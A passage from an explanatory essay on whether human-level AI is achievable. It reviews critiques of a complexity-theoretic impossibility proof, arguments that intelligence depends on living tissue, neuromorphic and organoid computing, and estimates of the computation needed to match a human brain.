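The main objection comes from the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that D first stands for the distribution of human behaviour and later for any distribution that an efficient process can generate. The samples given to M in step 2 have nothing to do with people. A method might learn from data on human behaviour but fail on data from an arbitrary efficient process.

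The appendix to the original paper requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof works, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this is probably impossible. If D is instead the distribution of human behaviour, the problem is about learning to act like a human, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to it.

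Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would apply to tasks that computers can already learn. The proof works equally well if one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Because a defender of the proof could reply that ImageNet was intractable and the networks got lucky, Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly tractable, telling bright images from dark ones.

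Suppose each pixel of a greyscale image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the image is labelled 1 if its average pixel value is above 128 and 0 if it is below. A learner can compute the average for each sample and put a cut-off anywhere between the brightest image labelled 0 and the dimmest image labelled 1. It will misjudge a new image only if the new average falls between those two. After m samples, the probability of this is at most 2/(m + 1). This is because, of the m + 1 images including the new one, only the brightest labelled 0 and the dimmest labelled 1 are next to the true boundary, and the new image is no more likely than any other to be one of them. With 999 samples, the learner is therefore wrong at most 0.2% of the time on average.

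If this learner replaces M in the proof, it receives strings whose labels have no connection with brightness, but it still returns a brightness cut-off. That cut-off may be right only half the time even when a perfect program exists, and then the procedure wrongly answers "chance". This is not a contradiction, because a brightness learner was never meant to handle such labels. Similarly, a machine that learned human behaviour well could fail on Hirahara's strings, and its existence would not make any NP-hard problem easy.

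Hirahara's hard cases are very unlike human behaviour. When a perfect short program exists, it computes a linear function, which reports whether the number of 1s in a certain subset of the bits is odd or even. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard method, easily finds some linear function that fits the samples. It is hard to decide whether a *short* program could also fit them.

The length limit K therefore matters more than it appears to. Anyone can write down such a rule in roughly n bits by marking which bits to count, so in the hard cases K has to be below about n, meaning the program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real neural networks are much longer than the descriptions of their inputs. A document of 100,000 words takes up about 5 million bits, while a network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion. Hirahara says that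 nobody has proved learning NP-hard without a tight limit on length, and that there are known obstacles to doing so. There is other evidence that some functions are unlearnable at any length, but it relies on assumptions from cryptography and concerns functions chosen to be hard.

### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But he sees three obstacles to a better proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data.

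One objection is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it. Van Rooij has stressed that D is not completely arbitrary, since an efficient process must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows strings of gibberish that no person would produce. Human behaviour has far more structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have the regularities of natural images. He says a proof that human behaviour is nonetheless "almost" arbitrary would be very interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

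A defender of the proof could also look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could recover the rule from examples. But people have little working memory, so they usually write the intermediate steps on paper, and if the training data include those steps, the rule may be easy to learn. Without them, the task becomes artificial, like predicting the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key. No learner can do that, including another person, so an AGI would not need to. It may also be that people follow only algorithms that someone has already written as code, which could be in the training data.

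The remaining obstacle to the proof is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no method beats any other, but on a particular problem a method with the right preferences can do very well. Convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns in every part of an image, are much easier to train on photographs than methods with no such preference. A proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to rule out every useful bias, including those nobody has thought of. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable one, but the theorem does not establish this.

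Van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeat their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without discussing Guerzhoy's argument. A Radboud University press release for the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". In the original paper, van Rooij and colleagues respond to the objection that existing systems often seem human-like. They argue that rigorous tests expose large differences, and that the errors must remain large however much the systems improve. Such errors would be evidence about current systems, but they can't fill the gap in the proof.

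### What the theorem would mean for brains

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that the way brains acquired their abilities is a problem for anyone who thinks both that people are physical systems and that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. On that view, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks that doubting P ≠ NP would then be more reasonable. The unlikely event is still possible because, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out about evolution, only planets where it happened have observers.

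A third possibility is that AI-by-Learning is intractable even though evolution produced human intelligence without a miracle, because making something can be much easier than recovering it from its effects. A computer can generate a random encryption key in an instant, but someone who sees only the encrypted messages may never find the key. Evolution did not have to match a given set of human behaviours, because human behaviour is whatever the humans it produced happened to do. But this defence makes the theorem less relevant to AGI, which only has to do the range of work that people do. An engineer, like evolution, could succeed with a mind that differs from ours in many ways.

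Children are a closer comparison with Dr. Ingenia, since they do learn from samples of human behaviour. After some years of watching and listening to other people, a child can respond as a person would to situations that nobody has demonstrated. The natural explanation is that evolution gave children brains suited to learning from other people, which is a strong inductive bias. If so, a system with the right starting point can learn human behaviour, even if it couldn't learn from arbitrary data. Finding that starting point could still be very hard for engineers, and evolution took much longer to produce a child's brain than they have spent looking.

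### Worst cases and particular problems

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of 2-SAT, the special case of SAT in which each constraint involves at most two variables. SAT is NP-hard, but 2-SAT has a fast algorithm, so being an instance of SAT does not make a particular list of constraints intractable. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* similarly argues that the problems people want to solve resemble one another and are not a random draw from all possible problems. This is presumably part of why AI has been so useful on tasks that look intractable in theory. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that AI already provides most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, although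 the mathematical question is still open.

Another objection, raised in *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013), is that complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit, while brains and computers are finite. An algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it needs only about 22,000 steps at n = 100,000. One that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps at n = 10, far too many to run. Showing that AGI is out of reach in practice would require estimating the actual number of steps for situations as complex as those people face.

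Researchers can sometimes prove that a specific learning problem is hard for a specific method. *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* discusses a problem in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the inputs are random, a rule that uses the wrong subset is right exactly half the time, even if it includes all but one of the correct bits. Training that improves a network in small steps therefore gets almost no indication of which changes would help. With 1,000 bits and a hidden subset of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible subsets. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem in roughly a billion steps if the labels contain no errors.

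A result of this sort about human behaviour would be strong evidence against the discovery premise, at least for the training methods it covered. It would have to involve something people do that gives a learner as little guidance as the hidden subset. Ordinary language and reasoning don't seem to be like that, because partial knowledge of them is useful. For example, someone who knows half the words in a sentence can often guess what it means.

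## Does intelligence depend on living tissue?

Even if some program could do the brain's work and people found it, running it might take more energy, time or material than anyone has. Several philosophers and biologists expect this because they think the particular chemistry of living cells gives the brain its abilities using few resources, and that a digital chip would need a prohibitive amount to imitate that chemistry. They dispute the feasibility premise, and their argument doesn't require the brain to do anything uncomputable.

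### Medium independence

A process is medium-independent if it can run in very different materials and still perform the same function. In Morse code, only the difference between short signals, long signals and pauses matters, so people can send the same message with a torch, a buzzer or pencil marks. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) explains that digestion, by contrast, consists of specific chemical changes to specific substances, so it cannot happen in a medium that lacks those substances.

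The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 to describe formal systems, which consist of tokens, such as the zeros and ones in a computer, and rules for manipulating them. He wrote that the same formal system could exist in many media "with no formally significant difference whatsoever". The material needs only enough distinguishable states to stand for the tokens. Gualtiero Piccinini instead applies the term to physical mechanisms and distinguishes it from multiple realizability, a weaker property. A mousetrap is multiply realizable because people can build one in many ways, but every mousetrap has to act on a mouse, so it needs certain physical properties, such as rigidity. A computation doesn't have to act on any particular object.

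Piccinini thinks that at least some brain processes are medium-independent, because only the rate and timing of spikes matter to them, and a silicon circuit could reproduce both. Critics answer that most spikes release a chemical at a synapse, and that the chemical's effect depends on the shape of its molecules. Nobody has yet ruled out that these chemicals carry part of the brain's computation. If they do, either some thinking is not computation, or some computation depends on its medium.

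Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, defends medium independence by arguing that to compute is to implement a formal system. On her view, brain chemistry can affect how the brain computes without making the computation itself depend on chemistry. Neal Anderson and Piccinini similarly argue on The Brains Blog, a philosophy site, that every implementation depends on its medium for its speed, size and energy use, but that other media could implement the same computation.

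This defence assumes that the brain implements a formal system. In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams distinguishes abstract mathematical objects from descriptions that are abstract only because they omit details. A model of the brain that leaves out its chemistry is a description of the second kind, and it doesn't show that the brain would work as well without the chemistry.

The dispute is partly about definitions, and neither answer would settle whether AGI is feasible. A mechanical computer of the sort Charles Babbage designed could run Microsoft Word in principle, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. The brain's computations might likewise be medium-independent but practical only in living tissue.

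### Practical medium dependence

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), therefore replaces the question of principle with one about cost. She credits Paul Thagard with an earlier version of the idea. Thagard argued in 2022 that human thought might be a kind of computation, and so independent of its medium in theory, while the energy needed to run it in other materials put it out of reach. In Chirimuuta's terms, what a system does is practically medium-independent if it meets two conditions:

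1. *Feasibility.* There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. *Richness.* That description is rich enough to account for every functional capacity that people have observed in the system.

If either condition fails, the system is practically medium-dependent. "Fundamentally different" means, for example, silicon instead of living cells, and "feasibly" means within a reasonable estimate of the resources people have, without relying on speculative technology. Chirimuuta counts only the brain's cognitive capacities, so a chip would not have to repair cell membranes.

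The conditions are hard to meet together. A description of every molecule in a brain would account for all its capacities, but no computer could run it. Computers can easily run present neural networks, but Chirimuuta says these reproduce only a few of the capacities of the brain areas they model. For instance, they leave out the chemistry that governs how synapses change, and they learn at very different rates from animals. The brain is practically medium-independent only if some level of detail between these extremes is enough to account for its capacities and simple enough for a computer to run.

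Chirimuuta thinks that most existing computers meet both conditions. A rigid plastic disc could replace a metal one in an old mechanical calculating device without changing anything that matters, and engineers could probably make digital electronics from other chemicals, though less efficiently. She doesn't expect quantum computers to meet both conditions, because ordinary computers cannot match their speed. So if the brain depends on its medium in practice, that would not make it unique or show that it doesn't compute.

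### The resource argument

Chirimuuta's reason for thinking that the brain fails the test comes from evolution. It goes roughly like this:

1. Brains are expensive. The human brain accounts for about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest, and our ancestors had to find that energy as food.
2. Large nervous systems still helped animals survive, so natural selection favoured brains that did more signalling with less energy and material.
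3. The cheapest way to signal is to use what the material already does. Cells had networks of chemical reactions for staying alive, and evolution adapted some of them to carry information.
4. A system that could easily move to another material has to ignore most properties of its present one. It gives up signals that those properties could have carried, and spends resources on keeping them from interfering.
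5. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have produced a brain of that kind. The brain's abilities probably depend on many particular properties of living cells, and a fundamentally different material could reproduce them only at a drastically higher cost.

Signaling with a forearm illustrates the third and fourth steps. Suppose someone sends messages by holding an arm either up or down, so each signal carries one bit. If the arm can instead point at any angle, and an observer can reliably tell 32 angles apart, each signal carries log₂32 = 5 bits. The second code carries more information because it uses the way an elbow bends, but this also makes it harder to transfer. A lamp with only an on-off switch could replace the arm in the two-position code but not in the 32-angle code.

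Computers constantly use energy in the way the fourth step describes. In *The case against medium independence* (The Brains Blog, 2024), Chirimuuta gives the example of cooling fans. Temperature has no meaning in a computer's code, so engineers use energy to keep it from disturbing the voltages that do have meaning.

An analogue machine computes with the physical behaviour of its parts, such as a current that varies smoothly, while a digital machine uses switches with a few fixed states. The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar compared the two in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998). According to a summary in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012), he found that analogue computation uses less energy at low precision and digital computation uses less at high precision.

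Averaging can make an analogue signal more precise, but each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise, which takes four times as many measurements. A digital machine needs only one more wire for each extra bit. Suppose, for illustration, that an analogue signal with b bits of precision uses 4ᵇ units of energy and a digital one uses 100b. At 4 bits, the analogue signal uses less energy, at 256 units against 400. At 5 bits it uses 1,024 against 500, and at 10 bits it uses more than a million against 1,000.

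Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes analogue and digital computation, spread over many wires of moderate precision, and that the brain probably works this way. This supports Chirimuuta's claim that using a material's own physics saves energy. But his calculation does not require the wires to be alive, and engineers can build analogue circuits in silicon. Chirimuuta accepts that analogue computers can be medium-independent in practice, and she does not argue that the brain is an analogue computer. Her case depends on how much of the brain's efficiency comes from properties that only cells have.

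### What chips would have to imitate

Chemical signalling is the main reason to think intelligence might depend on living tissue. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's metabolism and information processing are too entangled to copy one without the other. For example, ATP, which carries energy inside cells, also passes signals between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses through brain tissue and affects cells without a synapse. Astrocytes, long regarded as mere support cells, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including their startle response.

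Philosophers often imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Cao's examples show why this would be much harder than it sounds. A replacement chip would need to sense all the chemicals that its neuron responds to, release the right chemicals, and change its future responses as the neuron would have. Simulating all this in software would also be difficult, since simulating even one interaction between two proteins, lasting less than a millisecond, takes an enormous amount of computation.

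That is a strong objection to copying a brain molecule by molecule, but a weaker one to simulating only the effects of its chemistry. Thousands of molecules contribute to the strength of a synapse, yet an artificial neural network represents that strength with one number and can still learn. Some chemical signals may be equally easy to summarise, while others may act in so many ways at once that no short summary works. A list of the molecules involved doesn't show which signals are easy to summarise.

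The biologist Michael Conrad thought the main difference between brains and digital computers was that computers are programmable. A programmer can control a machine through written instructions only if its behaviour does not depend on the fine physical details of its parts. Otherwise, every new program would require adjusting the hardware. Conrad (1989) argued in *The brain-machine disanalogy* that this independence rules out the close link between structure and function that allows organisms to adapt. Brains change physically as they learn, and evolution can exploit physical interactions that no earlier organism used. A programmable computer could simulate such adaptation, but Conrad thought it would be too inefficient to match the cognitive abilities of organisms.

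Conrad made this prediction before neural networks did well at anything like the present range of tasks. Training changes a network's weights but not the chip, so at least some learning doesn't require hardware that rebuilds itself. Programmability does reduce efficiency, because some of the machine's resources go to making it programmable rather than to solving the problem, though the size of the loss would depend on the task. Conrad also accepted that machines nobody could program might match the brain's efficiency without being brains.

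Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that the brain has nothing like separate software. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) describes their view, which they call biological computationalism. They say that computation in the brain mixes discrete events, like spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and that the need to save energy shapes how it works. They also call it "scale-inseparable", meaning that ion channels, cells, circuits and the whole brain all affect one another. A programmer can ignore a computer's transistors, but Milinkovic and Aru think no level of the brain contains an algorithm that the levels below merely carry out.

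The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) answers the point about continuous changes with the example of digital music. Rounding the sound signal does no harm if the rounding error is smaller than the noise already there, and the same is true of a neuron's voltage. The post also points out that engineers separate a computer into layers so that people can understand and maintain it, which is of no use to evolution.

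The tangled levels are a bigger problem than the rounding. If Milinkovic and Aru are right, a modeller cannot know in advance which details are safe to omit. But a program can represent several levels at once and let each affect the others, as climate models do with clouds and ocean currents. The tangle makes such a program harder to write and slower to run. The added work and computing time are probably large, but the tangle alone doesn't show how large. Milinkovic and Aru accept that digital systems may become more capable, but they doubt that this would make them truly mind-like.

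### Evolved this way, or possible only this way?

The last step of the resource argument is its weakest. Anderson and Piccinini reply that a task does not depend on a medium just because it evolved there. Whether a structure implements a computation depends on the structure's properties, not its history. They add that the brain also has many properties that support its work without carrying information, so it is misleading to call the corresponding parts of a computer wasted.

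Chirimuuta could accept much of this, because her claim is about how much energy the brain's work takes. But animals and machines have different limits on energy use. If the brain uses 20 watts and this is a fifth of the body's total, the body uses about 100 watts at rest. A brain that was ten times less efficient would need 200 watts, which would roughly triple an animal's need for food and could easily be fatal. A data centre with a supply of 100 megawatts could do the brain's work even if its chips were five million times less efficient than the brain. Evolution may therefore have had no alternative to chemistry that used little enough energy, even if people have one for building machines.

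The resources needed to do without living tissue would rule out AGI on digital chips only if they exceeded what people can supply. A detailed copy of the brain may well require that much. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, report one estimate that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. But this figure depends on how much biological detail the copy contains, and the resource argument doesn't show that general intelligence requires that much detail.

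Silicon also has useful properties. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and a chip can copy a memory exactly and send the copy to other machines. The resource argument gives a reason to expect an efficient chip to use these properties, just as an efficient brain uses the properties of cells. The two might then do the same cognitive work in very different ways, with neither able to imitate the other efficiently.

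Some evidence suggests that the brain's fine details matter less than the argument implies. In 2018 Anton Arkhipov and colleagues simulated one layer of the visual cortex, both in detail and in an extremely simplified form. Chirimuuta acknowledges that the simplified version did surprisingly well compared with the detailed one. But the simulations covered only one small circuit, and slow chemistry probably matters least in its response to images over a short time. Learning, mood and attention would be harder tests.

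Anderson and Piccinini cite convolutional networks, which grew out of discoveries about the visual cortex of cats and now recognise objects well without modelling any of the brain's chemistry. Cao grants that neural networks have had striking success with narrow abilities and is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing more of them, but doubts that they can reproduce the whole collection of states that make up an animal's mental life. AGI lies between a narrow ability and a whole mental life, so success with vision is encouraging but doesn't settle whether computers can reach AGI.

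Cao also considers the reply that an answer is the same however a system arrives at it. A chess program can speak its move, display it or push a piece across the board, and the move is the same. Cao objects that this shows only that the output is medium-independent, not that the process producing it is. The objection is correct as a point about minds, but the output is what matters for most of the work that defines AGI.

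### What Chirimuuta's conclusion covers

Chirimuuta concludes only that human-like AGI is not feasible on digital hardware. Human-like AGI here means a system that has the full set of human capacities, "including consciousness and understanding", and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. She leaves open that neural networks may become, or already are, an "alien" form of cognition or intelligence. Such a system could meet the definition of AGI used for companies' ambitions in general, so her argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't show that the feasibility premise is false.

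If the definition of AGI includes consciousness, it is much harder to assess whether computers can reach it. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and Anderson and Piccinini also believe it involves something besides computation. But *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a physical difference between a simulated process and a biological one does not by itself show that biology is necessary, since the two processes might perform a similar function.

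*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle. It also finds that many of the features that theories of consciousness treat as signs of consciousness are close to those general intelligence needs. The two might therefore occur together in practice, but this would be a discovery about particular machines and wouldn't make living tissue a requirement for intelligence.

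### Brain-inspired chips

Engineers have tried to get some of the brain's efficiency without its cells. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout, usually by keeping memory next to the units that compute and having those units send signals only when needed. An ordinary GPU performs every multiplication in a large table of weights, including those that don't affect the result. Chiel and colleagues explain that the energy required grows with the square of the number of units, so doubling the units quadruples the energy. In brains, energy use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, partly because each neuron connects to about 10,000 others rather than to all of them.

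IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million artificial neurons and runs on about 70 milliwatts. It can perform 46 billion synaptic operations per joule of energy. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain, and draws at most 2,600 watts. In SpiNNcloud's more loosely coordinated design, many processors exchange signals without waiting for a common step.

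None of these neuromorphic systems has come close to general intelligence, and the leading language models run on GPUs and similar chips. The numbers also make the hardware look better than it is, because an artificial neuron is much simpler than a real one. But neuromorphic chips have shown that silicon can achieve some of the brain's energy efficiency. TrueNorth and Loihi 2 are digital, so their efficiency comes from how they organise computation rather than from living tissue.

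Chirimuuta would reply that these chips copy only the part of the brain that was easy to reproduce in hardware. Nearly all neuromorphic designs model how neurons send electrical pulses and ignore chemical signalling. A few researchers have tried more brain-like materials, including artificial membranes that contain structures like ion channels. These organic components can run on low voltages, but they tend to be slow, variable and unreliable. Neuromorphic chips therefore can't show how much a machine loses by leaving the chemistry out.

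### Computing with cultured neurons

Another approach uses the living cells themselves. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, describes how laboratories turn human skin or blood cells into stem cells and grow them, over about a year, into small balls of brain tissue called organoids. The laboratories place the tissue on an array of electrodes, which deliver signals to the cells and record their activity.

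In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that a flat culture of roughly 800,000 neurons had learned to play the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The company has since built the method into a product, the CL1, which people can buy or use over the internet. Earlier in 2026 a graduate student programmed the system to play the 1993 shooting game *DOOM*. Cortical Labs presents this as an example of what people with little experience can build in 7 to 10 days. The Swiss company FinalSpark has offered remote access to its organoids since 2023 and gave nine universities free access.

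As computers, these cultures are far behind digital chips, which people have programmed to play Pong since the 1970s. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, considers training the biggest challenge. The weights in a neural network stay fixed until the computer changes them, but living neurons keep firing and changing even without stimulation, and there is no equivalent of backpropagation for working out how to adjust each synapse. Thomas Hartung, a biocomputing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that a system that learns might need several years of training, as a person does.

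The poor performance of cultured neurons is weak evidence against practical medium dependence, because a dish of cells has no body, very little of a brain's structure and none of its long evolution. But their performance does show that living tissue isn't enough for intelligence. The cells already contain the chemistry that Cao describes, and without the right organisation they can barely play a simple game. Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, says that biological networks can learn from much less input than AI systems. If that advantage lasted as the cultures grew and took on harder tasks, it would be better evidence that cells contribute something that is hard to reproduce on chips.

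### Testing practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta suggests estimating how much computation it would take to simulate both the electrical and the chemical signals in a single neural circuit. The result would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply, which might improve, or a demand so large that no technology could meet it. This estimate would be useful, but for AGI the computation needed to do the circuit's job matters more than the computation needed to copy it.

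An experiment could get closer to that by starting with a model that includes the chemistry and removing one part at a time. Dopamine, for example, helps control learning from rewards. A modeller could replace the simulated dopamine with a single number that makes recent changes to the synapses larger or smaller, then check whether the model still learns the same tasks as quickly. If simple replacements worked for most of the chemistry, the brain would be much less medium-dependent than Chirimuuta thinks. Her view would gain support if the model kept losing abilities and only a detailed simulation of the molecules restored them.

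This would also help determine whether neurotransmitters carry part of the brain's computation. Researchers would have to find out whether the molecule itself matters, or only an effect that something else could produce. Showing that blocking a transmitter disrupts thought would not be enough, because cutting off the power disrupts a computer too, and that doesn't make electricity from one particular power station part of the program.

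Someone who believes that intelligence depends on living tissue could name a cognitive task that digital systems should be unable to do at any affordable cost, before anyone has tried it. This test bears most directly on AGI and doesn't require a model of the brain. One candidate might be learning a complicated new job from a few days of experience. If a digital system then did the task, that ability at least would not require living cells. Repeated failure would be harder to interpret, since the cause might be a bad program rather than the chip.

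## Estimates of the computing power and energy needed to match a brain

Chirimuuta proposed estimating the computation needed to simulate one neural circuit, including its chemistry. Cruder estimates already exist for the whole brain, and they vary enormously. The lowest implies that a single gaming graphics card could do a brain's work, while some of the highest imply that it would take several hundred thousand AI data-centre chips.

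Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The unit is useful even if the brain doesn't perform FLOPs, because the estimates are of how much arithmetic a digital computer would need to do the same work.

### Four ways to make an estimate

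The most detailed attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He assumes the computability premise and asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right program. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only existing one. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

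He considers four methods:

- *Mechanistic.* Count the events in the brain that matter for its work, and multiply by the arithmetic needed to model each one.
- *Functional.* Find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain.
- *Limit.* Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to work out the most computation it could be doing.
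- *Communication.* Estimate how much information the brain moves around, and assume that it does as much arithmetic per message as existing computers do.

Carlsmith discusses the communication method briefly, citing an estimate by the research group AI Impacts of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The functional method goes back to Hans Moravec, who applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec estimated from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and he assumed that each fibre carries ten such results per second. The retina therefore performs the equivalent of 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, so the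 whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

More recent neural networks predict the spikes that leave the retina, and they use at least 10,000 times as much arithmetic as Moravec allowed. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, partly because the networks may be much larger than they need to be. Other parts of the brain are hard to use for a different reason. For example, a network that labels photographs performs one of the visual cortex's tasks, but nobody knows what share of the visual cortex's work that task represents, and Carlsmith suggests that the question may not have a meaningful answer.

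### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method starts with the spikes that arrive at synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second on average:

- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10¹³ events per second
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵ events per second

Many older estimates used 100 spikes per second per neuron. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate as an average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

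In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this with one addition, so each event takes one FLOP. The number added does not have to be very precise, since measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. Carlsmith's higher figure is 100 FLOP per event. This would cover Sarpeshkar's estimate of about 40 FLOP to model how a spike's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, with room for other complications. The total for synapses is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

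The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. A unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs about 100 FLOP/s, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many more of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. It needs 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents that produce a spike, needs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks this is probably more detail than is needed to do what the brain does.

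Learning might add little to the computing power required. In a neural network, calculating how to adjust the weights takes about as much computation as running the network, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected something similar for the brain. He also expects the other signals, such as the gases and the slow chemicals that Cao describes, to add little. Many of them act over seconds or affect whole groups of cells at once, so a computer could update them rarely. Carlsmith acknowledges that he is mostly following neuroscientists, who may concentrate on spikes because their instruments detect them best.

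His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s depends heavily on counting arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per update, updating every millisecond takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Updating only on a spike, at 0.1 spikes per second, takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times less.

### How complicated is one neuron?

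A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, the branches that lead to its cell body. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and signals that arrive close together on one branch can have more effect than the same signals spread over several. Simple models leave this out and add up the signals as if the branches were wires.

According to one argument, simulating the processing in dendritic branches takes little extra computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and a nonlinear step (such as deciding whether a threshold has been passed) takes ten. Without branches, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, or 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches of 100 inputs, each branch needs 110 FLOP and the cell body needs another 20 to combine them, for a total of 1,120, or 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branches than inputs,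 so the computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

This saving partly disappears if the computer handles synapses only when spikes arrive. For a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, the computer would process only about one spike per millisecond. If it also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, the branches would take about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the synapses.

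A 2020 result suggests much higher computing requirements. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. So the difficulty seems to come from what those receptors do in the dendrites.

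Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, by counting possible computations in dendrites and elsewhere in the neuron.

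There are reasons to think 2 × 10²¹ is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. Multiplying by 100 billion also treats every neuron as a large cortical one. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, and most of the rest are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses each. Counting only the cortex lowers the estimate to about 3 × 10²⁰.

A more basic problem is that predicting something can take far more computation than the thing itself does. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would address this problem by trying to teach a single living neuron a task the seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, the case for very high estimates would be much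 stronger.

### The case for a lower figure

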